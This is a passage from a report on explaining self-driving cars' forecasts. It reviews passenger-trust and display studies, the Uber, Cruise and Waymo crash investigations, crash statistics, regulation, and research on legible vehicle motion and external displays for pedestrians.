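### What people do with their trust

Most of these studies asked people how they felt, but *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) also recorded how participants behaved. Thirty people sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph, and tried to earn points by finding the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. Now and then a stopped vehicle appeared ahead. Participants knew the car could brake in an emergency but couldn't steer round the stopped vehicle. They lost 15 points for getting within 250 feet of it before changing lanes, and 25 for a collision or an emergency stop.

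Each person drove three ten-minute sessions. In one, the car gave no messages about obstacles. In another, a voice reported the situation, and in the third it also suggested what to do. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and by recording how much people watched the road, how long they waited before taking over, and their heart rate.

Petersen and colleagues report that information about the situation increased trust, in both what people said and how they behaved, and that this helped them do better on the letter task. The agreement between words and behavior matters because questionnaires are common in this field. If people said they trusted the car but kept checking the road, their answers would be a poor guide to reliance.

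The researchers treated waiting longer for a voice message before acting, and so coming closer to the stopped vehicle, as a sign of trust. This is sensible if the warning system is dependable, because the driver can keep working until the message comes, but it would be dangerous if the system missed one obstacle in ten. None of the three conditions included a system that sometimes missed a stopped vehicle, so the study can't separate appropriate reliance from overreliance.

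The letter task result may be the useful one for passengers. If a short spoken message lets them stop watching the road, they can read or work. A display that needs constant attention might explain more but still make their journey worse.

### When explanations expose mistakes

A detailed explanation can reveal that the car has misunderstood something. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested how passengers react to this in *A Transparency Paradox?*. Each of 39 people took three rides of about four minutes, in varying order, in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. During the rides, a voice announced what was on the road and why the car acted as it did.

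The three rides took different routes through the same simulated town, with a similar mix of events, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all of them. The rides differed mainly in their explanations. On one ride they were vague, with a cyclist called a "vehicle" and a red light called a "traffic sign". On the other two they were specific, but the researchers had added some perception errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or saying that a green light was off. One of the 22 explanations was wrong on the second ride, and 12 of the 24 were wrong on the third.

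| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Vague explanations | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanting to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

When half the explanations were wrong, people felt more anxious than on either of the other rides, and less safe than when only one was wrong. They also pressed a button about five times per ride to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe, compared with about twice on the other rides. One participant said hearing a pedestrian described as a cyclist made them slightly anxious and likely to want to take over, though they still felt safe.

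Passengers gave vague explanations that hid errors almost the same safety ratings as specific explanations with a single error. The difference between vague explanations and those that were half wrong was not statistically significant either. These ratings do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe.

The mistakes in the simulator were harmless, because the researchers added them to the explanations without letting them affect the driving. A passenger who knew this would have had no reason to be anxious. But a passenger in a real car can't know that the mistakes are harmless, and a car that gets half of what it describes wrong will probably make a bad decision sooner or later, so it is sensible for her to lose some trust in it.

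The errors also differ in importance. Calling a van a bus would rarely change what the car should do, but not recognising a green light might. A passenger who hears either mistake has to guess whether it matters. An engineer could classify the errors by their effect on the plan and announce only the ones that matter, but passengers would then overestimate the car's perception.

A worse problem with vague explanations is that they can hide the car's errors. "Stopping because of the traffic sign" sounds the same whether or not the car has read the light correctly, so it would keep passengers equally calm in a good car and a bad one. Passengers couldn't learn from such explanations how much to trust the car. Omeiza and colleagues did not test this directly, which would have required two rides with vague explanations and different numbers of hidden errors. They had only one vague ride, and its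 error rate is unclear. The paper lists it as 0% in one place and says in another that there might be some errors.

Carmakers have an obvious reason to be vague. Colley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that manufacturers were unlikely to give customers graphics that exposed a car's weaknesses. They suggested using the graphics online instead, to teach the public what the technology can do.

### Adjusting the display to the passenger

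Most display studies last a single session, so they can't show what happens once the novelty wears off. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) followed 74 Americans over three days as they took simulated rides at their own computers. The graphics could include detected objects, pedestrians' intentions, other vehicles' forecast paths, the car's own path and cars hidden behind buildings.

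The display had 16 settings, such as whether to show the forecast paths and how large and transparent to make them. On the first day, some participants used a design by experts, some made their own, and some rated a series of designs while an algorithm searched for settings they would like better. Another group saw no graphics on any day. The researchers then randomly assigned the participants with graphics either to keep their first day's design or to have it adjusted again on the second and third days based on their latest ratings.

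Participants whose display design was adjusted daily rated its usefulness 6.3 out of 7, averaged over the three days, compared with 4.9 for those whose design stayed fixed. The first group's mental load fell from 7.3 on the first day to 4.4 on the third, on a scale from 1 to 20. Most of that fall came by the second day, which the researchers think may partly reflect people getting used to the task.

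Their trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, but the evidence that the adjustments caused this is weaker. Average trust over all three days was higher in the adjusted group, but that average includes the first day, when both groups were still treated the same. The day-to-day change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups, whereas the changes in usefulness, perceived safety and mental load did.

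The study doesn't isolate the effect of forecasts, because the algorithm changed many parts of the display at once. All the measures were ratings, and no one tested whether participants could predict what the car would do or would notice a mistake.

The method also risks hiding forecasts that look wrong. The algorithm looks for settings that make people report more trust, more perceived safety and less mental load, regardless of how well the car drives, and hiding such a forecast could improve all three ratings. For the invented driver in low sun, the algorithm would tend to choose Display 1. To aim for appropriate trust, it would have to be rewarded when people trusted the car less in situations the car handled badly.

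### What riders see on the screen

Two studies from 2023 tested displays in real vehicles. One was by Flohr and colleagues, and the other was *What and When to Explain?* by Kim and colleagues, which looked at both the content and the timing of explanations. According to a 2026 paper by Colley and colleagues, both studies confirmed that showing what the car has detected and where it plans to go can improve the passenger's experience and help maintain appropriate trust. These results are encouraging because a passenger in a moving car has more at stake than someone watching a video. But they don't show whether forecasts of other road users add anything.

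Most screens in commercial cars show small models of nearby vehicles and people around a model of the car, with a line for its route or intended path. Häuslschmid and colleagues tested a similar display in 2017, a "world in miniature" based on Tesla's. It increased trust more than an animated chauffeur did, although participants disagreed about whether they needed such a display.

A rider can tell what kind of information a screen gives her by looking at how it displays the oncoming car. A model of that car alone shows only that the software has detected it. A line in front of her own car shows a route or a plan. A forecast would appear as a line, a label or a shaded area showing where the oncoming car may go next. To see why her car brakes in the street scene, she would also need to see the less likely left turn. Without these, she can check whether her car has detected the other car but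 not what it predicts the other car will do.

For most passengers, this may be a reasonable choice. The 2022 study suggests that showing forecasts for everyone on a busy street would clutter the screen and tire people out, and neither that study nor the 2023 one found that forecasts raised trust. A designer could still show a forecast when it changes the car's plan, for example by drawing the possible left turn as the car begins to brake for it. Avetisyan and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations given before an action raised trust more than explanations given afterwards, so the best moment is probably just before the passenger feels the brakes.

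Nervous passengers may want more than this. In 56 interviews about automated journeys, Wintersberger and colleagues found that people wanted more feedback in situations where they trusted the car less. An operator could offer a button that reveals more detail, or a voice assistant that answers "why did we stop?" The assistant would need access to the forecast and the plan. Otherwise it might give a plausible answer that doesn't match the car's actual reason for stopping, and a passenger might trust the car more because of it.

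## Oversight: when understanding lets someone prevent or correct an error

A passenger may trust the car more once she knows why it stopped, but that doesn't make the journey any safer. The safety argument for understandable forecasts needs four premises:

1. Forecasts sometimes fail in ways that endanger people.
2. A person who understands a forecast can tell when it is wrong.
3. The person can tell in time.
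4. The person can then do something that improves the outcome.

Suppose a safety driver sees 100 dangerously wrong forecasts on a screen. She recognises 80 as wrong, 40 of them early enough to act, and brakes correctly for 36. Counting all 36 overstates the screen's benefit, because she would have braked for some of these dangers just by watching the road. If she would have braked for 30 of them anyway, the screen prevented six crashes.

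Three well-documented failures on public roads establish the first premise and help to test the others.

### A pedestrian whose track kept restarting

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software made of her, moment by moment:

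| Time before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
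| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software forecast an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its type. For example, it usually assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's past positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It could forecast a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk only from the observed speed of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label. A forecast that kept her past positions and assumed constant velocity would probably have shown her crossing.

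The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around the woman. Uber had programmed the car to hold back braking for one second in such emergencies, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the safety driver to step in. The car did not alert the driver during that second. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

For most of the last six seconds, the safety driver had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking. She would not have needed to see the car's forecast to do this, and the tablet in the car showed only the route and the car's movement.

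Forecasts on the tablet might have given an attentive driver an extra clue. Most of the forecasts in the table look plausible on their own, but a trained observer would have recognized from the changing label that the software was not classifying the object consistently. The driver would have had to look away from the road to notice this. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put a second employee in each car to monitor its path on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, and returned to two people per car after the crash. A second person might have noticed the changing labels but would have had only about three seconds to interpret them and warn the driver.

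Uber's engineers had far more time. They had designed the rule that discarded past positions, and the company trained its safety drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. An engineer who considered both facts could have tested what happened when such a person's label changed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep past positions and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. It also stopped holding back emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software forecast the woman's path correctly 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time.

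The investigators could diagnose the forecasting error because the car had stored its labels, forecast paths and plans. An inward-facing camera showed where the driver was looking. The road video alone would have been misleading, because the pedestrian becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. When investigators visited the site at night, they found a person could see much farther than the video suggested.

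### A bus that hid its own front half

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car was travelling at about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal (2023) reports moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

Cruise explained the error to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). According to the report, the car detected both halves of the bus pulling out from a stop. The rear half then blocked the car's view of the front half. The software predicted that the hidden front half would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late.

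The software's assumption that the two halves of a bus move together was correct. A simpler system that treated the rear half as an ordinary vehicle might have braked sooner, because it would have relied on only the visible part.

Nobody was at the wheel. A safety driver could have seen the bus slow and braked, again without knowing the forecast. A passenger could have seen this too but could not have braked. As in Tempe, the engineers had the best opportunity to correct the mistake. They had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks earlier, and could have found it by simulating a bus that braked while its front half was hidden.

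The recall report doesn't say which records Cruise used for its diagnosis. Engineers would have needed either a stored forecast or enough sensor data to rerun the software; camera images alone would not have been enough. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles within two days. It also identified the general conditions for the error, which could have happened with other articulated vehicles.

### One towed pickup, two collisions

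On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says that neither car was carrying riders and nobody was hurt.

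Both cars wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Neither its statement nor NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) gives the path that the software predicted, so outsiders can't tell whether it predicted, for example, that the pickup would turn out of the lane or speed up. The report also doesn't identify the records Waymo used.

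The gap between the collisions was long enough for someone at Waymo who knew about the first one to tell other cars to keep away from the tow truck, even without understanding the forecast. Neither document includes the time when Waymo's staff learned of the first collision. But engineers needed to understand the forecasting error to correct it for other towed vehicles. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024.

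### Which people meet the premises

The three cases and the tests in earlier sections suggest the following answers for each person:

| Person | Can they recognise a wrong forecast? | Can they do so in time? | What can they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Sometimes, with training and a suitable display | Only if attentive and already expecting trouble | Brake or steer |
| Driver supervising a partly automated car | Less often, without that training | As above, with less practice at watching | Brake or steer |
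| Robotaxi passenger | Only if the screen shows the forecast | Rarely | Ask the car to pull over, or call the operator |
| Remote assistant | Yes, if the car sends its forecast | Not within seconds, perhaps within minutes | Advise the car or warn others |
| Engineer | Yes, with logs and simulation | Before release, or before the next crash | Change the software |
| Crash investigator | Yes, if the car stored the forecast | Only after the crash | Identify the cause and recommend changes |

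A remote assistant is an employee who helps driverless cars over a mobile connection, often when a car sends a request for advice. A car may not send a request if its forecast is confident but wrong. In the Cruise case, a request sent when the bus began to slow would probably have come too late for an assistant to help.

Drivers can take control, but staying attentive is hard when the car rarely needs them to intervene. The NTSB calls the resulting lapses automation complacency. The Tempe driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. On the fatal trip, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. A better explanation on a screen would not have helped while she was watching her phone.

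Drivers can also make things worse by overruling a correct decision, as in the earlier example of the oncoming car's front wheels. A fair test of a display would count these mistakes as well as the errors drivers catch.

Understanding helps a driver more if she gains it before the emergency. The safety driver in the CW-Net cyclist test, for example, had several runs to become more cautious, and didn't have to interpret a score and brake in the same second. A safety driver in Tempe who knew that the software handled people outside crosswalks poorly could have watched for them, or switched to manual driving where they often crossed.

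### Letting drivers correct the forecast

A driver who spots a wrong forecast usually has to take over the driving. Wang, Weisswange and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level*, built a system in which the driver corrects the forecast instead and the car plans its response. If she expects a lorry to move into her lane, she looks at the lorry and presses a button.

The system has to work out which vehicle she means, even if the eye tracker is slightly off. For each vehicle $v$, it calculates

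$$e_v = \frac{d_v}{r_v}$$

where $d_v$ is the vehicle's distance from her line of sight and $r_v$ is its distance from her own car. It selects the vehicle with the smallest value. A lorry 40 m ahead and 2 m from her line of sight scores 0.05, while a car 10 m ahead and 1 m from the line scores 0.10, so the system selects the lorry.

The software then raises the lorry's lane-change probability to 1 and makes a new plan. The planner still checks whether the next lane is free, so the driver doesn't have to. For this reason, the researchers say her input can't compromise safety. But if she is wrong, the planner will prepare for a lane change that never comes and may brake or swerve needlessly. With the probability set to 1, it also stops allowing for the lorry staying in its lane.

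The 2021 paper reports only the researchers' own test drives in a simulator. In one, the driver pointed out a van about to join the motorway, and the car slowed smoothly. Without the driver's input, it braked hard when the van pulled out. In another, the driver pointed out a sports car stuck behind a lorry, and the automated car changed lanes early enough to avoid slowing down. The driver sometimes reported a danger that the software had already forecast.

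A year later, *Hybrid Eyes* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar system on 15 people. Participants tapped the steering wheel twice instead of pressing a button. Each had three sessions, with the system only in the second, in motorway scenes designed to be hard for the software. The car came within two seconds of the vehicle in front an average of 4.8 times with the system and 7.0 times without it.

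Only 49% of the inputs changed how the car drove. The planner did not respond to vehicles more than 100 m away, for example, and a correct forecast often required no change. Eleven of the 15 participants said the car's response was sometimes unclear, and nine were annoyed or confused when they selected a vehicle and nothing noticeable happened. Participants also couldn't tell what the software had already forecast, so they didn't know when their input was needed. Their trust did not change significantly.

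The study shows that drivers can improve a forecast without taking over, at least in scenes chosen to give them the opportunity. It doesn't show how often their mistaken warnings would make ordinary driving worse. The method also works only while the driver is watching the road, so it would not have helped in Tempe.

### Judging the car by its crashes

Many engineers would argue that a car should be judged by how often it hurts people. Passengers use lifts and aircraft without understanding their control systems. A robotaxi passenger can do little about a bad forecast, so explaining it to her would prevent few crashes, and a driver who misreads an explanation may cause one. Automatic safeguards can prevent crashes without anyone understanding them. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the car's standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, avoided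 hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations.

The crash figures strongly support this view. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's results for 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes over that distance. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where predicting what other road users will do matters a great deal, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower.

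These are Waymo's own calculations, but independent researchers have reached similar results with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

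*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 90% lower for Waymo than for recent cars with modern driver assistance. This suggests that Waymo's advantage isn't mainly due to modern emergency braking, which is how some critics explain comparisons between new robotaxis and all cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

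There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less, and they do so without a driver who understands their forecasts. A low crash rate wouldn't show the same for a car that needs supervision, because it measures the software and the driver together. Drivers may be catching many of the software's errors.

A crash rate also can't identify a fault. Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so at the current rate it would have about 34 injury crashes. Chance alone would typically move that number by about six in either direction. If a software update introduced a forecasting error that caused one extra injury crash every 10 million miles, the error would add five crashes a quarter, which analysts could easily mistake for bad luck. The overall rate would rise to 0.77 per million miles, still about 80% below the human rate.

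In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Someone reading those totals would not have learned that the software discarded a pedestrian's past positions.

Averages can also hide differences between places. The IIHS found a lower crash rate than for human drivers overall, but a 4% higher rate in Austin, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. A difference that small could be due to chance. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse deaths separately, according to the same article.

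Companies can find dangerous faults before the faults appear in crash figures. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites. No Waymo car in Phoenix had been in a reported incident related to motorway construction, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

Outsiders have less data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. Infobae quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

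Engineers may be able to fix a recorded failure without understanding the forecasts, by retraining the software on it and checking that it no longer crashes. But Cruise had to understand how its software treated the hidden half of the bus before it could say which other vehicles might cause the same error. The case for understanding forecasts, rather than relying on crash rates alone, is therefore strongest for engineers and investigators and weakest for passengers.

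### What the law requires

Vehicle law mostly requires companies to record events and inform users, and says much less about explaining forecasts.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a log of events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres. The UN rules for driverless systems adopted in June 2026 also require on-board data storage.

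*European Union.* Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to keep a similar log, which includes requests to a remote operator. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, in areas such as hiring and credit, but not of a car's decision to brake.

*United Kingdom.* The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a car can signal someone to take over, that person must be able to notice the signal and have time to respond. The Act also allows the government to require companies to collect and share information, but leaves much of the detail to later regulations.

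In the United States, a federal order in force since 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Recall reports must describe the defect. Cruise and Waymo each described a wrong forecast but entered "not reported" in the separate field for the defect's cause. California's vehicle code requires automated cars to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked for safety requirements for companies that test automated cars on public roads (letter from NHTSA, 2020).

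None of the provisions described here requires that a driver, passenger or investigator be able to understand a forecast. A log of events would show when a car began an emergency manoeuvre but not what it had expected the other road user to do. The manufacturer could reconstruct the forecast by running the same software again on the sensor data, but an outside investigator would need the company's help.

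Storing the forecasts themselves would take little space. The largest forecast Waymo's benchmark allows has 768 positions, which take about 6 kilobytes at 4 bytes per coordinate. Ten such forecasts a second for the last 7 seconds before a crash would fill less than half a megabyte uncompressed. A rule requiring cars to store forecasts would help investigators only if the car made separate forecasts and its planner used them.

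## Legibility: what pedestrians and other drivers can tell from outside

Pedestrians and other drivers never see a self-driving car's forecasts. They often have to work out whether it will stop before it has finished slowing down, using its movement, its lights and, on some vehicles, a sign meant for them.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automated vehicle also has to infer other people's intentions from movement, context and traffic rules. But its developers can make its movements easier for other people to anticipate.

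### Legible and predictable movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that legibility and predictability can conflict, though people often treat them as the same quality. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) define both in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. Movement is *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and *predictable* if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. They compare this to handwriting, since people write neatly for others but scrawl in a diary, where nobody expects neatness.

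Their model assumes that people expect efficient movement. It gives every movement a cost, such as its length, and treats costlier movements as exponentially less likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an observer gives to a goal $G$ is then

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\,\exp\big(V_G(S) - V_G(Q)\big)$$

where $S$ is the starting point, $Q$ is the current position and $V_G$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from there. A goal becomes more likely the more the movement has reduced the remaining cost of reaching it.

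Suppose a car is approaching two free parking bays 10 m ahead, centred 1.5 m to the left and 1.5 m to the right of its line. Let the cost be distance in metres, much as *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses path length. If the car drives straight towards the right-hand bay, an observer who started with even odds gives that bay a probability of 0.61 when the car is halfway there. If the car instead swings out to 1.75 m right of its original line by that point, the probability is 0.72, and the whole path is only 19 cm longer. The swing makes the movement more legible but less predictable, so it would help a driver hoping for the left-hand bay but seem slightly odd to an attendant who had sent the car to the right-hand one.

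Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole movement by averaging the probability given to the true goal, $G^*$, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

A common choice of weight is $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the duration of the movement.

They tested these ideas online with 432 people, who watched a dot, a robot or a human reach for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew which object was the target. On a measure that combined speed and correctness, the movements designed to be legible scored 6.75 and the direct ones scored 5.73. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The difference between the two kinds of movement was statistically significant but accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

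Other participants imagined the movement they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. They rated the direct movement as a better match for the dot and the human, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected the robot to do, each described a different path. People watching a car may disagree in the same way. A pedestrian used to drivers who creep up to crossings will expect something different from one used to drivers who stop well back.

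Exaggeration also has a limit. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, Dragan and Srinivasa exaggerated the dot's motion more and more, and legibility rose and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme version were less confident halfway through than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither object. A car that swerved sharply to signal a turn could similarly look as though its steering had failed.

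### Movement that reveals the rest of a plan

At a crossing, a pedestrian usually knows roughly where the car is going, which is down the road. She doesn't know whether it will get there before or after she crosses. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, studied this kind of uncertainty. They call a plan *t-predictable* to the extent that a person who knows the overall goal, $G$, and has seen the first $t$ actions can infer the rest:

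$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the actions in the plan. The planner can change both the beginning and the end of the plan, and it searches for an end that is easy to guess from the beginning. In one example, a robot has to visit five targets. On the shortest route it goes to target 5 first, and an observer can guess that 4 comes next but not the order of the other three. If it starts at target 1 instead, the remaining order of 2, 3, 4, 5 is obvious.

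In an online experiment, 200 participants predicted the remaining order best when they had seen as many moves as the plan was designed for. The model's estimates correlated closely (0.87) with how often people were right on each layout. But plans designed to be clear after two moves often began strangely, and some participants found these plans misleading or frustrating, even though they predicted them well.

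The researchers then had 14 people work with a real robot that drove between targets projected on the floor. Each participant steered a small remote-controlled robot to the third, fourth and fifth targets to switch off an alarm before the larger robot arrived. People succeeded more often when the larger robot's first move revealed the rest of its route, and 12 of the 14 preferred that robot to the one that took the shortest route.

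This is good evidence about cooperation with robots, but it isn't evidence about traffic. The participants' job was to predict the robot, and a wrong guess led only to a failed trial. Parts of the method would also work badly on roads. When Fisac and colleagues extend it to continuous movement, the robot takes the narrower of two passages because there are fewer ways through it, whereas a car should usually take the wider of two gaps in traffic.

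### Early and late braking at a crossing

An invented crossing shows how much the timing of braking can matter. A pedestrian at the kerb gives even odds that an approaching car will yield. The car is a type that usually brakes early when it yields. Early braking has a probability of 0.8 if it is going to yield and 0.2 if it isn't, since it sometimes slows for other reasons. When she sees the car brake early, her belief that it will yield rises to

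$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

Another type of car doesn't brake until it is near the crossing, just before a bend. Cars often slow there anyway, so late braking has a probability of 0.5 if the car is going to yield and 0.4 if it isn't. The pedestrian's belief that the car will yield rises only to about 0.56.

| | Early-braking car | Late-braking car |
|---|---|---|
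| Chance of this braking if the car will yield | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of this braking if it won't | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Her belief that it will yield, if she sees the braking | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Her belief that it will yield, if she doesn't | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The last row matters for safety because a legible car also has to make clear when it is *not* going to stop. If the early-braking car keeps its speed, the pedestrian has a good reason to stay on the kerb, but she learns very little if the late-braking car does the same.

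*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), on robots that help a person with a task, scores single actions in a similar way. It compares how likely an action is if the person has the goal the robot inferred with how likely it is under the most confusable alternative. Early braking is 4 times as likely if the car is going to yield, and late braking is only 1.25 times as likely. If the pedestrian starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure before she steps out, she needs odds of nine to one. After early braking, one more independent clue that is 2.25 times as likely from a yielding car would be enough. If every clue were as weak as late braking, she would need ten independent clues in total.

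The accuracy of her belief depends on her assumptions about the car. If she has learned from human drivers that braking usually means yielding, she may apply the first column of the table to the late-braking car. She would then be 80% sure when she should be 56% sure.

The calculation also omits much of what a pedestrian knows. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a paper on robots that meet people in hallways, notes that the map and earlier behaviour can affect what people infer. Its own calculation uses only the possible intentions and the cost of the observed path. On a road, a marked crossing or a queue behind the car could change the pedestrian's starting odds before the car brakes.

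### External displays

A designer can also put a light or sign on the outside of the car, called an external human-machine interface (eHMI). According to *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), eHMIs are most likely to help when a car begins to slow. People usually read a car's intentions well from its movement, but a slowing car could be yielding, approaching cautiously or responding to uncertainty.

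A display is one more clue, so its value depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose the late-braking car has a light that comes on in 95% of encounters where the car will yield and 1% of encounters where it won't. If the braking and the light are independent clues, a pedestrian who sees both can be 99% sure that the car will yield. If the light instead comes on in 20% of encounters where the car won't yield, she should be only 86% sure. She can't know how reliable the light is until she has met many such cars.

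Colley and colleagues tested a light band that pulses slowly when a car intends to yield. In virtual reality, 40 people took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver, with and without the light. As drivers, they met a deadlock at an unmarked intersection, where each of three vehicles had to wait for another. In all three roles, people felt safer, trusted the automated cars more and found the task less demanding with the light. The automated car yielded in every encounter, so the study can't show what people would do if the light came on and the car kept going.

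Displays also seem to make people more willing to cross before a car has stopped. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) compared the choices of 153 people in crossing scenarios with and without a display. With the display, the share who would wait for the car to stop before crossing fell from 41% to 30%, and the share who would cross once they were sure the car had detected them rose from 22% to 28%. Crossing earlier saves time if the car does stop. But a car that has detected a pedestrian may not plan to yield, and people who step out earlier have less protection if the display is wrong.

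*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which displays shortened crossings by about one second, and says this may not justify their cost. It treats the car's own movement as the baseline that any display must improve on, which is sensible because every car already has it.

Most experiments involve one pedestrian and one automated car. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, put 45 people aged 20 to 28 in a virtual street with two lanes of automated cars to cross. Some cars had signs with an instruction for the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). Others had signs that described the car ("Braking" or "Driving"). The average waits before crossing were:

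| Cars with signs | Instructions | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s | 11.7 s |
| Near lane only | 7.6 s | 8.9 s |
| Far lane only | 9.1 s | 9.5 s |
| Both lanes, same kind of sign | 13.6 s | 15.0 s |

Signs in one lane shortened the wait, but signs in both lanes made it longer than having none. Ratings of mental effort followed the same pattern. The longer wait may have been appropriate, because in some scenes one lane yielded and the other didn't, and someone who sees "Walk" in one lane and "Stop" in the other ought to hesitate.

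More worryingly, a sign on a yielding car in one lane could lead people to pay too little attention to cars in the other. This happened mainly when the yielding car was in the lane the pedestrian would cross second. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent less time looking at the non-yielding cars, and less time waiting, than was normal without the sign. This measures careless crossing, which is more common than being hit.

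Instructions misled people more often than descriptions in these scenes, although participants had rated instructions as more useful and satisfying. This is probably because "Walk" applies to everything the pedestrian is about to do, while the car displaying it has reliable information only about its own behaviour. "Braking" describes only that behaviour, though it is harder to act on.

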